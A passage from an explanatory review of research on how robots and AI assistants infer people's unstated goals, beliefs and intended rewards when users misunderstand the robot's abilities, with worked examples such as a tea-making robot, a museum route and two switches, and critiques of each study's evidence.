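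| Fluent | Cheapest plan for tea plus this fluent | Unexplained steps | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tea comes from good leaves | 5 | 0 | 1 |
| Robot has used the ladder | 5 | 0 | 1 |
| Ladder is next to the cupboard | 4 | 1 | 0.37 |
| Tea contains water | 2 | 3 | 0.05 |

Wanting good leaves explains every step in the user's plan, so that fluent gets a weight of $e^0 = 1$. Wanting water explains none of the three extra steps, so its weight is $e^{-3}$, or about 0.05.

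Two of the four weights are poor guesses about what the user wants. Using the ladder scores as high as the good leaves, although it is only a way to get them, and water scores lowest, although no one would accept tea without it. The formula gives high weights to things people go out of their way for, and water takes no extra effort. These errors only affect the order of the robot's questions. They can't make it serve tea without water, because it keeps every fluent in its goal until the user rejects that fluent.

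The formula also tests one fluent at a time, so it can miss both wishes when a user has two unstated ones. If the user's plan had three more steps for fetching biscuits, wanting the good leaves would not explain those steps, and the weight for the leaves would fall from 1 to 0.05. The weight for the biscuits would be no higher, because wanting them would not explain the three ladder steps.

The robot then estimates the value of asking about each fluent:

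$$V_Q(f) = p(f \in G^*)\,V(f \in G^*) + \bigl(1 - p(f \in G^*)\bigr)\,V(f \notin G^*)$$

$V$ measures how certain the robot would be, after that answer, about whether it can achieve the true goal. Computing it exactly would mean testing every candidate goal, and the number of candidates doubles with each fluent. Mechergui and Sreedharan therefore use a shortcut based on the fluents that could block the robot, which in the tea example is only the ladder. Asking about the ladder has a value of 1, because a "yes" means no plan exists and a "no" means the robot can go ahead. Asking about any other fluent has a value equal to the probability that the user needs the ladder used.

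By these formulas, the ladder question should come first whenever that probability is below 1, and a single question should be enough. But when Mechergui and Sreedharan ran their own version of the example, which has more fluents, the robot asked 4.2 questions on average over ten runs, with a maximum of 8. With eight fluents in random order, the ladder would come up after 4.5 questions on average, so the ordering doesn't seem to have helped much here. One possible explanation is that their program used the ladder's weight of 1 directly as a probability, which would give all the questions the same value and make their order arbitrary.

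### Twenty-five planning problems

For the main experiment, Mechergui and Sreedharan took five problems from each of five domains used in the International Planning Competition, a regular contest between planning programs. They used each problem's original goal as the true goal and its original actions as the robot's model. They made the stated goal by removing one random fluent from the true goal, and they made the mental model by randomly removing some of the actions' preconditions and delete effects (the facts that an action makes false). They ran the procedure ten times on each problem and compared it with having the robot ask about every unstated fluent in the expected state.

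| Domain | Problems needing no questions | Average questions in the other problems | Average if the robot asked about everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld | 0 of 5 | 5.2 | 5.8 |
| Driverlog | 4 of 5 | 14.1 | 23 |
| Elevators | 3 of 5 | 10.4 | 24.5 |
| Logistics | 2 of 5 | 10.3 | 12 |
| Rover | 4 of 5 | 29.3 | 55 |

In 13 of the 25 problems, the robot asked no questions because it could achieve the entire expected state. One of these was a Rover problem with 69 unstated fluents. This is the best result in the paper, and it shows how much a robot can learn from a plan that it may be unable to follow. Even the slowest problem took only about 35 seconds on average, not counting the time a person would need to think about 29 questions.

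The procedure saved less in the other 12 problems, where the robot asked about 63% of the questions it could have asked. In the first Blocksworld problem, it asked 6.4 out of a possible 7. Mechergui and Sreedharan suggest that the procedure saves little in Blocksworld because the expected states there contain few fluents. But it saved almost as little in three Logistics problems with 12 fluents each, while the two Logistics problems with 13 required no questions.

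Another explanation is that removing delete effects can make the expected state contradictory. If picking up a block no longer makes "the block is on the table" false, the simulated user may expect the block to be on the table and on top of another block at the same time. The robot can't achieve both, so it has to keep asking until the user has rejected enough of these leftover facts. This would result from how the researchers made the mental models, and real people would rarely expect a block to be in two places.

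The comparison also doesn't show whether the probability formula is useful. A robot that asked questions in random order, but started and stopped by the same rules, would also have needed no questions in the 13 easy problems. Mechergui and Sreedharan compared their procedure only with asking about everything, so the savings in the other 12 problems might come mostly from stopping early.

### Users who are easier than people

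The experiment used simulated users instead of people. They answered every question correctly, and a planning program wrote their plans, so they made no mistakes in reasoning. Their false beliefs all came from deleting preconditions and delete effects, which makes actions look easier and less destructive than they are, so every simulated user overestimated the robot. Unlike the tea drinker who has never heard of the grabber, they all knew about everything the robot could do.

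Correct answers may be the hardest of these conditions to meet outside a simulation, because a false belief that distorts someone's plan can also distort their answers. A user who believes the ladder is the only way to reach the good leaves might well tell the robot that it must use the ladder. Under the procedure, one mistaken "yes" is enough to end the search, so the robot would report that no plan exists, even though it could have made excellent tea with the grabber.

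The robot also has to know the user's mental model, which it could use to correct the user's false belief about ladders. Mechergui and Sreedharan describe their approach as the inverse of explanation because the robot instead leaves the belief alone and uses it to work out what the user expected. This could be useful when the user has already left for work. They next hope to relax the assumption that the robot knows the mental model.

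Finally, the guarantee holds only if the expected state includes the user's whole true goal. If the user also needs the tea by four o'clock, and nothing in their plan achieves that, the robot will never ask about it. It could then achieve the whole expected state and still disappoint them.

Other researchers have tried to infer goals from less than a complete plan. In *Pragmatic Instruction Following and Goal Assistance*, Zhi-Xuan, Ying and colleagues (2024) developed an assistant that combines a person's actions with an ambiguous instruction. A language model estimates how likely the instruction would be under each possible plan. The assistant's conclusions closely matched those of human raters. In *Open-Ended Goal Inference through Actions and Language for Human-Robot Collaboration*, Ghose, Gitelson and colleagues (2025) also combine actions with language, without requiring the person's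 goal to come from a fixed set.

### The same problem for language models

Sikes and Sreedharan (2026), in *Do You Even Know What I Want?*, gave the goal alignment problem to large language models. In their example, a customer asks a bank's chatbot to pay the rent. The customer expects it to schedule a credit card payment for the end of the month, but it immediately pays from their current account, which leaves them with overdraft fees.

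Sikes and Sreedharan generated 500 problems in five planning domains. They hid one to five of the goal's fluents from the robot and added two to four false facts about the starting situation to the mental models. The language models received both models and the user's plan, and had to name the user's true goal. None of them asked a question without being told to, though the prompts asked for an immediate answer.

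The best of the models with usable results, Qwen3.5-27B, identified 75% of the hidden fluents in the Rovers domain and between 44% and 66% in the other four. It was much worse at getting a whole goal right, with no fluent missing and none added. In the Satellite domain it found 74% of all the goal fluents, but its answer was entirely correct in only 12% of the problems. The lower figure matters more, because a robot that works from a nearly complete goal may still use the poor leaves. Performance improved greatly in some domains when Sikes and Sreedharan told the models to ask questions first, with another language model that knew the true goal playing the user. The models they tested were fairly small by 2026 standards.

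In *BASIS*, Ruan, Wang and colleagues (2026) report an exploratory study of real conversations between programmers and AI coding agents. They judged about 47% of the users' instructions to be incomplete or incorrect for the underlying task. The agents noticed the problem and adapted in only 19.1% of those cases. They mostly followed the instruction literally or only asked for clarification.

Ruan and colleagues give the example of a user who sees an error message about a missing software package and asks the agent to reinstall it. The package is already installed, but the program is running in a different environment on the same computer. Reinstalling the package does exactly what the user asked but leaves the error in place. The agent should work out that the user wants the program to run, rather than try to recreate everything the user expects, since the expected fresh installation is part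 of the mistake.

A coding agent has to infer its user's mental model from the request and the conversation. Using 390 artificial scenarios, Ruan and colleagues compared simply asking a model for help with telling it to infer the user's beliefs first and use them in its solution. The second prompt usually led to better solutions, and raised the average score of GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, by 13 points. Another language model scored the solutions, but its scores agreed well with those of human experts on a sample of 300.

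## The museum route and the stops that seem unavoidable

The tea robot's procedure needs a complete plan from its user, but people often name only a goal. *Inferring Implicit Goals Across Differing Task Models* (Tulli, Vasileiou and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for that case. In its example, a tourist asks a robot for a route to an art museum. The tourist doesn't know the city has a metro, so they expect to cross the river and pass through the city centre, which they also want to visit. Because of roadworks, the robot sends them by metro, and they reach the museum without seeing the centre.

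The tourist had no reason to mention the centre, because they thought every route went through it. People rarely ask for something they expect to happen anyway.

### Bottlenecks on a small map

A bottleneck state is a state that every successful path from the start to the goal must visit. An implicit subgoal is a bottleneck in the mental model that the person wants the robot to visit on the way. To see how the two models can disagree, suppose the city looks like this:

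| | Mental model | Robot's model |
|---|---|---|
| Possible routes | hotel → park → bridge → centre → market → museum; hotel → riverside → bridge → centre → market → museum | hotel → interchange → museum; hotel → interchange → centre → museum; hotel → interchange → market → museum |
| Stops on every route | bridge, centre, market | interchange |

In the robot's model, roadworks have closed the bridge. The metro lines run one way from the interchange to the museum, so a passenger can stop at the centre or the market, but not both. The tourist believes three stops are unavoidable, but the robot's shortest route avoids all three.

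Here each state is a place, which makes bottlenecks easy to find. If the robot also tracked whether the tourist had eaten lunch, the centre would become two states, one before lunch and one after. Neither would be a bottleneck, although every route would still go through the centre.

People also leave things out for other reasons. The tea drinker wanted good leaves, but the poor ones were within reach even in the drinker's own mental model, so this method would never consider the good leaves as a subgoal. *Inferring the Unspoken* (2026) gives another explanation, that speakers say only what their listeners can't supply. Someone who tells a robot to "prepare an apple" leaves it to decide whether to wash or cut the apple, and the paper proposes looking for the answer in that person's past behaviour.

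### Allowing for many possible mental models

In Tulli and colleagues' approach, the robot starts with a set of possible mental models, so it doesn't need to know exactly what the tourist believes. The set may be infinite. For example, the tourist might think that the chance of getting stuck in traffic on the bridge is 1%, 2% or anything in between.

Which stops are unavoidable depends only on which moves are possible, not on those probabilities. The robot can therefore replace each random action with a deterministic one for each possible outcome. All the traffic estimates above then produce the same model. With a finite number of states, only finitely many of these simplified models exist.

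The robot tests each state in each simplified model by attaching a penalty to the state and a smaller reward to the goal. If the best policy still earns more than zero, it must reach the goal without passing through the state, so the state isn't a bottleneck. The robot puts all the bottlenecks it finds into a single list of candidates.

Next, it looks for the largest sets of candidates that it can visit on the way to the goal. It first tries the whole list, then drops one candidate at a time until it can visit all those that remain. On the map above, it can't include the bridge in any route, so the largest achievable sets are the centre alone and the market alone.

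Tulli and colleagues call their assumption about the mental model weak because the initial set can include every model that the states allow. But a robot that allowed for every model would learn nothing from that set. For any place in the city, one can imagine a road network in which the only road to the museum runs through that place, so every place would be a candidate. The method lets the robot ask fewer questions only if it already has some idea of what the tourist believes.

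Combining the bottlenecks into one list also loses information. Suppose that only the centre is unavoidable in one possible mental model, and only the market in another. A tourist who wants to visit the centre as an implicit subgoal must have the first model. The robot therefore does not need to ask about the market, but the method still treats the market as undecided.

### Which question to ask first

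Planning the questions is itself a decision problem. Its states record which candidates the tourist has confirmed and which they have rejected, and its actions are questions. If $B$ is the set of undecided candidates and $K$ the set of confirmed ones, the expected cost of asking about $s$ next is

$$Q(B,K,s) = C(s) + P(s \in I_G)\,V(B \setminus \{s\}, K \cup \{s\}) + P(s \notin I_G)\,V(B \setminus \{s\}, K)$$

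$C(s)$ is the cost of the question, $I_G$ is the set of implicit subgoals, and $V$ is the lowest expected cost of the questions that remain. $V$ is zero once the robot can stop asking. As in the tea example, the robot stops asking when no route includes all the confirmed stops, or when one route includes all the confirmed and undecided ones.

The robot should first ask about stops it can't reach at all. The bridge is like the ladder in the tea example, since a "yes" would end the search. The robot must ask before it can settle on a route, because no route is certain to satisfy the tourist until the tourist answers the question about the bridge.

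Suppose each answer is equally likely to be yes or no. The robot then asks an average of 1.75 questions if it starts with the bridge and 2.25 if it starts with the centre.

In a 2025 preprint, Tulli and colleagues present a proof that this order is optimal, but they assume that both answers to every question are equally likely. Suppose the tourist needs the bridge with probability 0.1, and the centre and the market with probability 0.9 each. Starting with the bridge then takes about 2.7 questions on average, while starting with the centre takes 2.1, because the robot will probably discover quickly that the tourist wants two stops it can't combine. A robot with good estimates of what people want should sometimes ask about the unreachable stop later.

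### Fewer questions, longer computations

Tulli and colleagues tested the method on small grids with randomly placed obstacles. They used a plain maze, a grid divided into four rooms, one with puddles that carry a penalty, and one with valuable and dangerous rocks. They compared the number of questions the method needed with the number asked by a robot that asked about every bottleneck. In the main comparisons, the robot had 20 possible mental models, and they ran each configuration three times.

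| Environment | 4×4 grid: method / all | 6×6 grid: method / all | 8×8 grid: method / all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maze | 2.6 / 3.9 | 3.8 / 6.8 | 3.2 / 11.6 |
| Four Rooms | 2.0 / 3.7 | 3.2 / 3.7 | 3.2 / 3.2 |
| Puddle | 3.3 / 4.8 | 4.3 / 7.7 | 3.2 / 11.6 |
| Rocks | 2.5 / 4.8 | 4.1 / 6.9 | 3.2 / 11.6 |

The number of questions fell most on the 8×8 grids, where the robot asked 3.2 instead of 11.6 in three of the four environments, but it did not fall in Four Rooms. The three good results are identical, possibly because bottlenecks depend only on where the robot can go, and puddles and rocks change only the rewards. If so, the three results together provide little more evidence than one would.

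The statistical evidence is weaker than the averages suggest. For the 4×4 grids, the paper reports significant reductions in questions for Four Rooms (p < 0.001) and Rocks (p = 0.012), but the same p-values appear on a chart of running times. It also lists an average reduction of 0% for Four Rooms beside counts of 2.0 and 3.7, so at least one of these figures is probably wrong. For the 6×6 grids, the p-values are 0.053 for Puddle, 0.073 for Rocks and 0.411 for Four Rooms, all above the usual threshold of 0.05. The paper gives no p-values for the 8×8 grids.

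Computing time grew quickly with the size of the grid. The robot needed two or three seconds to plan its questions on a 4×4 grid, but on an 8×8 grid the step that filters out unreachable bottlenecks took more than five minutes on a server with 64 processor cores. The time grows partly because the robot has to keep track of which candidates it has already visited. With 12 candidates, a grid of 64 squares becomes a problem with $64 \times 2^{12} = 262{,}144$ states, and a city has far more than 64 places. In theory, asking about the unreachable stops first can shrink the planning problem exponentially, but on these grids it made the computation only about 5% faster.

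### Asking people which robot they would buy

The 2026 version added a user study, which the preprint had left for future work. Tulli and colleagues recruited 54 people online and showed each two robots, one that asked about every possible location or action and one that asked a single question. In one scenario, the person wanted to pass the port on the way to a museum and believed a ferry was the only way there. In the other, they wanted coffee and expected the robot to use the dark roast beans on the shelf, because they believed it couldn't reach the light roast in the fridge or pantry.

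Of the 54 participants, 37 (68.5%) said they would buy the robot that asked one question (p = 0.009). The preference was stronger in the museum scenario, where the other robot asked 22 questions and 20 of 28 participants chose the one-question robot. In the coffee scenario, where the other robot asked five, 17 of 26 chose the one-question robot, which could easily be chance (p = 0.16).

This is reasonable evidence that people dislike answering 22 questions about a museum trip, though nearly a third of participants still preferred the robot that asked more. But it is poor evidence that the method finds out what people want, because the researchers wrote the unstated wishes into the scenarios.

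The participants' answers are more worrying. On average, 68% of the answers matched the robot's best course of action, but the researchers counted almost everyone's answer about loading coffee beans as a mistake. Tulli and colleagues take this as a sign that people's models differ from the robot's. They may be right, but their method depends on correct answers as much as the tea robot's method does.

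### Learning what someone believes

One way to find the set of possible mental models is to look at how people act. *Where Do You Think You're Going?* (Reddy, Dragan and Levine, 2018) starts from the idea that people who act badly may be acting well according to false beliefs. For example, a driver who skids on an icy road might have braked correctly for a dry one.

Their method gives a person several tasks with known goals and looks for beliefs that would make the person's actions sensible. It assumes that people choose actions according to

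$$\pi(a \mid s) = \frac{e^{Q(s,a)}}{\sum_{a'} e^{Q(s,a')}} \qquad Q(s,a) = \mathbb{E}_{s' \sim T}\bigl[R(s,a,s') + \gamma V(s')\bigr]$$

$Q(s,a)$ is how good the person expects action $a$ to be, and $T$ is what they believe about which state will follow. The reward $R$ is known, so the program can adjust $T$ to make the observed actions as likely as possible.

A single task isn't enough for the program to infer what someone believes the buttons do. If they are trying to reach one landing site, anything they do fits the belief that every button will take them straight there. With several landing sites, the same beliefs have to fit all the attempts. Reddy and colleagues also tried limiting the beliefs to effects that some action could really have, which helped when the person's beliefs were fairly close to the truth.

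Twelve people tried the method in Lunar Lander, a game in which the player fires thrusters to land a spacecraft between two flags. The players often crashed, as if they underestimated gravity, and the program inferred that they expected a slower game. For each button press, it then worked out what the player expected to happen and took the action that would come closest to that in the real game. With this help, players landed successfully more often and crashed less. Their agreement with the statement "My intended actions were carried out" rose from 2.75 to 5.25 on a seven-point scale.

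The players may instead have known how strong gravity was but been unable to react in time. Reddy and colleagues acknowledge that someone with perfect knowledge might still plan with a simplified model because the real one is too demanding. That would be an inferential gap, but the program would record it as a knowledge gap. The difference doesn't matter much if the program only corrects button presses, but it would matter for a robot deciding what to explain.

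### An odd goal or a false belief

Reddy and colleagues knew what the players were trying to do, but a robot often has to infer a person's goals and beliefs at the same time. One action can be evidence of either. Suppose a tourist walks along the river every morning instead of taking the shorter path through the park. They may like the river, or they may think the park is closed. If both explanations predict the same walks, watching a hundred more walks won't help the robot tell which is right. The robot would learn more on a day when the tourist has to meet a friend in the park.

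Gong and Zhang (2020), in *What Is It You Really Want of Me?*, tried to infer both people's wishes and their beliefs from how they rated a robot. In their example, a robot vacuum avoids the living room because it gets stuck on hardwood floors. An owner who doesn't know it gets stuck may rate this sensible decision poorly. Their method assumes that raters use their own wishes and beliefs to work out what the robot should do, then rate it higher the more closely its actions match.

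In a simulation on a 7×7 grid, the rater believed that the commands for up and down were reversed. Two methods that assumed the rater's beliefs were correct learned roughly the opposite of what the rater wanted, while Gong and Zhang's method recovered the right pattern.

They then asked people to rate a robot that fetched coffee and sometimes used an umbrella in the rain, at the risk of spilling the coffee. Some people rated a humanoid robot and others a mobile one, with 12 valid responses for each. People thought the humanoid was more likely to spill the coffee, although the researchers had made it less likely to, and they cared more about the humanoid getting wet. The method inferred both the false belief and the preference from the ratings. A version that ignored false beliefs inferred instead that people cared more about the mobile robot getting wet. With so few responses, this shows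 that such a reversal can happen but gives little evidence of how often it does.

Gong and Zhang accept that different combinations of wishes and beliefs can still explain the same ratings. A 2018 proof by Armstrong and Mindermann shows that behaviour can't reveal people's preferences without some assumption about how they make decisions. Gong and Zhang reply that they make such an assumption by fixing in advance how raters turn wishes and beliefs into ratings. That answers the proof but doesn't remove the ambiguity. Their method uses prior assumptions to choose between the combinations that fit the ratings, and if those assumptions are wrong, more ratings of the same kind may not correct them.

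Shaheen, West and Zhang (2026), in *Empirical Evidence and Analysis of a Critical Pitfall in Reward Learning*, tested whether false beliefs affect feedback in a randomised trial with 211 people, mostly students. Participants helped an elf plan a route to a cookie without falling into holes. The researchers told some of them that the ground was stable and others that it was slippery, and nobody saw the elf move. Participants who thought the edges were more dangerous favoured routes suited to slippery ground, whether they were choosing between routes, correcting them or placing obstacles in the elf's way. A system that assumed they knew the ground was stable could wrongly infer that they preferred longer routes. The instructions also had an effect that the measured beliefs didn't explain, so some participants may have been doing what they thought the researchers wanted.

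A rough estimate of someone's beliefs may still be useful. *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (2022) describes experiments with simulated people who underestimated how often their moves would go wrong. When their behaviour differed only slightly from the inference method's predictions, the error in the inferred reward was also small.

Newer methods use more than one kind of evidence. In *Structured Machine Theory of Mind from Agent Trajectories*, Doering, Malladi and colleagues (2026) compare simulated pedestrians' long-term habits with their recent walks. Someone who has stopped going to their usual café, for example, may believe it has closed. But the program learned to make such inferences from simulations labelled with each pedestrian's true beliefs and desires, and no such labels exist for real people. Doering and colleagues do not claim that behaviour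 alone would be enough to infer these beliefs and desires.

*Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026) deals with the possibility that someone showing a robot how to do a task concentrates on some features and neglects others. The robot asks for more demonstrations that focus on the neglected features, and assumes that the person attends to different features in each set.

A robot can also infer a person's beliefs from what they have had a chance to see, without guessing their goals. If the washing robot notices that the flatmate locked the back door after the owner left, it can infer that the owner probably thinks the door is still unlocked. *Inferring World Belief States in Dynamic Real-World Environments* (2026) reports success with a robot that passively watched a person in a household and tracked their beliefs about the household. The robot could then pick out objects that the person needed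 to be told about. However, the experiment assumed that people have perfect perception and recognise objects as the robot does.

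## Two switches and a reward that misleads the robot

A robot that knows what a person believes can use this knowledge to interpret a reward as well as a goal. In *Handling Reward Misspecification in the Presence of Expectation Mismatch*, Sreedharan and Mechergui (2024) study people who choose a reward function for a robot they misunderstand. They presented their framework, expectation alignment, at NeurIPS 2024 under the same name. In their example, a supervisor wants a robot to reach a safe end state but is mistaken about which of two switches leads there.

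Suppose the robot can press only one switch, and nothing more happens afterwards. The left switch leads to an unsafe state and the right switch to the safe one. The robot's model is correct about this, but the supervisor believes the reverse and offers 10 points for pressing the left switch. The robot presses it, earns 10 points and ends up in the unsafe state.

### From expectations to rewards

Sreedharan and Mechergui assume that people begin with expectations about what the robot will do, then look for a reward that will make it do that. An expectation sets a limit on how often the robot visits certain states. To measure this, they use the occupancy frequency of a state $s$ under a policy $\pi$:

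$$x^{\pi}(s) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^{t}\,\mathbf{1}[s_t = s]\right]$$

The term $\mathbf{1}[s_t = s]$ is 1 if the robot is in $s$ at step $t$ and 0 otherwise. The formula gives the expected number of steps the robot spends in $s$, with later steps counting for less. Multiplying it by $1-\gamma$ gives the share of its time the robot spends in $s$, with the same weighting.

The expectation set $\mathbb{E}^H$ contains everything the person expects, with each expectation written as a triple of a set of states, a comparison and a number. The supervisor expects the robot to reach the safe state, $\langle\{\text{safe}\}, >, 0\rangle$, and never to enter the unsafe one, $\langle\{\text{unsafe}\}, =, 0\rangle$. Sreedharan and Mechergui assume only that this notation can capture what people expect, not that people have such numbers in mind.

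Someone might write a reward function instead of listing their expectations because the list could be extremely long, while a reward function may take only a few lines of code. People also leave out things they consider impossible. Someone who thinks the robot can't jump onto the table, for example, has no reason to tell it to keep off.

The person's planning function, $\mathcal{P}^H$, represents what they think the robot will choose. Given a model and a reward function, it returns a set of policies. A careful reasoner's planning function might return every optimal policy, while a careless reasoner's might return policies that the robot would never follow.

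A reward function is human-sufficient if, in the person's mental model, every policy they think the robot might choose meets all their expectations. A human-sufficient reward function is misspecified if at least one policy that is optimal in the robot's model breaks an expectation in that model. The reward of 10 points for the left switch meets both definitions.

This definition, unlike that of a misaligned goal, counts only optimal policies and depends on the mental model, which determines the rewards the person would accept.

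### Can one reward suit both models?

Sreedharan and Mechergui's first theorem is that sometimes no reward function is both human-sufficient and correctly specified for the robot. They conclude that it no longer makes sense to talk about the person's "true" reward function.

Whether the two switches are such a case depends on what the supervisor can reward. The paper contains both kinds of reward function, since some of its formulas attach rewards to actions taken in a state and others attach them to states alone. It doesn't compare the two for this example, but the comparison takes only a few lines:

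| What earns the reward | Supervisor accepts it if | Robot does the right thing if | One reward for both? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pressing a switch | left earns more than right | right earns more than left | No |
| Reaching an end state | safe earns more than unsafe | safe earns more than unsafe | Yes |

If only switch presses earn rewards, the theorem holds. A tie between the switches doesn't help, because pressing either would then be optimal in the robot's model, and the robot might press the left one. The theorem allows the supervisor to expect only some of the optimal policies, and the result still holds if they expect at least one.

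If the supervisor can reward end states, they can offer 10 points for the safe state and nothing for the unsafe one. They will expect the robot to press the left switch, and it will press the right switch instead. Their mistake will do no harm, because they rewarded the outcome they wanted and the machine will be safe.

So the example is partly about how people write rewards. They often reward steps along the way, and Sreedharan and Mechergui cite experimental evidence that people build their own solutions into reward functions. But some conflicts remain even when states earn the rewards. Suppose a company wants a patrol robot to spend between 30% and 60% of its time in the yard, and the rest indoors. It believes that the robot's slow mode would give 10% in the yard and its fast mode 50%, but the real figures are 50% and 90%, so only the slow mode meets the goal. The company will expect the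 fast mode only if the yard earns more than indoors, but the robot will choose the slow mode only if the yard earns less, so no reward for being in either place can achieve both.

This case, which isn't in the paper, needs an expectation with both an upper and a lower limit. The paper's experiments attach rewards to states, and the robot only has to reach a goal and avoid certain squares. If a suitable policy exists in both models, a reward for the goal and a large enough penalty for the forbidden squares will work in both. The theorem is true, but the experiments don't include the kind of problem it describes.

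### Learning a reward that the person knows

The theorem matters because well-known approaches to value alignment assume that the person has a true reward function for the robot to discover. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) proposed one such approach, a game in which a person and a robot receive the same reward. Only the person knows the reward function, so the robot has to learn about it from what the person does.

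The shared reward gives the person a reason to teach the robot. In one example, the person makes two items, then the robot makes either 50 paperclips and 50 staples or 90 of one kind. A paperclip is worth $\theta$ to the person and a staple $1-\theta$. If $\theta$ is 0.49, the person does slightly better in the short run by making two staples, worth 1.02, than one of each, worth 1. But a robot that expects people to ignore it would take the two staples as a sign that the person prefers staples, and would make 90 of them, worth 45.9. If the person makes one of each, the robot makes 50 of each, worth 50, which more than makes up for the 0.02 lost at first.

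In this game, both players know how actions change the world. The formal definition has a single transition function, so it can't describe a supervisor who is wrong about the switches. If that supervisor taught by pressing the left switch, a robot that assumed the supervisor shared its model would infer that the supervisor wanted the unsafe state. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues, 2018) relies on the same assumption when it treats the person as a "full information agent". This assumption allows its method to solve larger problems and to drop the assumption that the person is rational.

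Sreedharan and Mechergui object that the approach avoids the question of how people specify objectives, and that the robot's estimate of the reward may still be wrong or incomplete. But the robot remains uncertain and can keep learning. In a longer task the supervisor would also see what the left switch did, although the game cannot represent a player who discovers this. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also note that their method for computing the best pair of strategies assumes that someone can program both players in advance, which they call "clearly infeasible in reality".

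### When the person knows the robot is learning

Fisac, Gates and colleagues (2017), in *Pragmatic-Pedagogic Value Alignment*, replaced the perfectly coordinated person with one based on psychological models of teaching. This person knows that the robot is learning and chooses actions partly for what they will teach it. The robot knows this and interprets the actions accordingly. The probability that the person takes action $a_H$ is

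$$\pi_H(a_H \mid s, b_R, a_R; \theta) \propto e^{\beta Q(s, b_R, a_H, a_R; \theta)}$$

Here $b_R$ is the robot's current belief about the objective $\theta$, $a_R$ is its action, and $Q$ is how well the pair can expect to do from then on. Because $Q$ depends on $b_R$, an action is more attractive if it would correct a mistaken belief of the robot's. A high $\beta$ means the person rarely makes mistakes.

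In a simulated kitchen, a person wants to make soup, but the robot believes they are making salad. The person waits instead of chopping spinach. If the robot ignores the possibility that the person is teaching it, it learns too little from this. The pragmatic robot infers that someone who wanted salad would have added the spinach to show it, so it switches to soup.

With four possible recipes and $\beta = 5$, the pair made the right meal 97% of the time. This fell to 46% when the person acted as if the robot already knew the recipe and the robot assumed the person would act that way. With $\beta = 1$, the figures were only 29% and 24%. All the cooks were simulated and behaved exactly as the robot modeled them.

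The method allows for errors in the person's choices, so it covers part of the inferential gap. But it assumes that the person can work out what the robot believes and knows what each action does. A supervisor who knew the robot was learning would still press the left switch, and the robot would treat this as a deliberate message. Fisac and colleagues also mention that a person and a robot may settle on different codes. Pressing a blue button could mean "fetch the blue object" or, just as consistently, "fetch the red one".

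Assuming that people are teaching can mislead a robot when they aren't. *Literal or Pedagogic Human?* (Milli and Dragan, 2019) gives the example of a robot that watches someone walk along a pavement and has to infer whether walking on the grass is allowed. If it is, someone who is only trying to get somewhere uses the grass half the time, while a teacher always uses it to show that it's allowed. If both possibilities were equally likely initially, a robot that assumes the person is only trying to get somewhere assigns a two-thirds probability to the grass being forbidden after seeing this. A robot that assumes the person is teaching is certain that the grass is forbidden.

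Milli and Dragan proved that a literal robot with a teaching human never does worse than a teaching-aware robot with a literal human. Demonstrations from 60 people on a grid with safe and dangerous colours supported the theorem. Even when people were trying to teach, the literal robot was slightly more accurate at inferring which colours were safe, though the difference wasn't statistically significant. The teaching-aware robot's model of teachers had been fitted to the same kind of data and predicted people fairly well, so a good model of people doesn't guarantee good conclusions about what they want.

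### Treating the reward as evidence

Inverse reward design allows for mistakes in the reward function itself. Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, assume that the designer tested a reward function, or at least imagined its effects, in a particular training world. A reward function tells the robot how to behave in that world, but it may be unreliable elsewhere. If $\tilde{w}$ is the reward the designer wrote, $w^*$ the one they really have, and $\tilde{M}$ the training world, then

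$$P(\tilde{w} \mid w^*, \tilde{M}) \propto \exp\left(\beta\,\mathbb{E}\left[w^{*\top}\phi(\xi) \mid \xi \sim \pi(\xi \mid \tilde{w}, \tilde{M})\right]\right)$$

The expression inside the exponential is how much true reward the robot would collect in the training world if it followed the written reward. $\phi(\xi)$ counts the features of a path $\xi$, such as how many squares of grass it crosses. Designers are more likely to write rewards that work well in the training world, and the robot uses this to infer which true rewards are plausible.

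In the main example, a designer called Alice programs a robot to reach a target quickly and keep off the grass. She never thinks about lava, because her training maps contain only dirt, grass and the target. Any reward for crossing lava would have produced the same behaviour on those maps, so the robot learns nothing about what she thinks of it. When the robot meets lava, it plans for the worst plausible reward and goes around. In the experiments, this robot entered lava less often than one that took Alice's reward literally. The same caution would also make it pass by unfamiliar things that are valuable, such as a pot of gold.

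The method assumes that the person has a true reward and is fairly good at designing a reward for the training world. A follow-up, *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018), keeps both assumptions. Neither assumption requires the training world to match the real one, so the method suits the two switches better than Sreedharan and Mechergui's criticism suggests. They say their theorem rules out the method because the method looks for a single reward function that applies in both worlds.

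But the robot could use the supervisor's mental model as the training world. It would then have two plausible explanations for the 10 points for the left switch: the supervisor cares about the switch itself, or about the safe state they expect it to lead to. Under the robot's own model, the best switch to press depends on which explanation is true. A robot that considered only rewards for states would press the right-hand switch, while one that also considered rewards for actions would have a good reason to ask. The theorem shows only that some problems have no suitable reward. This means inverse reward design isn't guaranteed to work, but not that it fails whenever a person is mistaken.

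### Working backwards from the reward

In their own method, Sreedharan and Mechergui try to recover the person's expectations rather than the true reward. They assume that the robot knows the mental model and that the person's planning function returns every optimal policy. They consider only two kinds of expectation, that the robot must visit certain states and that it must avoid others.

If the person accepted the reward, every policy that is optimal in their mental model must meet their expectations. The states they want the robot to avoid must therefore be among those that none of these policies visits, and the states they need it to visit must be among those that all of them visit. The candidates for required states resemble the bottlenecks in the museum example, but only the *optimal* routes have to pass through them.

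The robot finds the candidates with linear programs, which maximise a weighted sum under constraints that are also weighted sums. Occupancy frequencies suit this because the value of a policy is just the reward in each state multiplied by its frequency, added up. The frequencies also have to be consistent with how the world works:

$$\sum_a x(s,a) = \delta(s,s_0) + \gamma\sum_{s',a'} x(s',a')\,T^H(s',a',s)$$

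The left side is the time spent in $s$. The right side is 1 if the robot starts in $s$, plus the discounted flow into $s$ from other states under the mental model's transition probabilities $T^H$.

For each state, the robot runs two tests among the policies with the highest possible value. It looks for the one that visits the state most often, and if even that policy never visits it, the state might be forbidden. It also looks for one that never visits the state, and if none exists, the state might be required. Each test is a linear program, so an 11×11 grid with 121 states requires 242 of them.

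The robot then switches to its own model and looks for a policy that agrees with both lists. Each candidate has a variable $d$ that measures how far the policy departs from it, and the robot minimises their sum:

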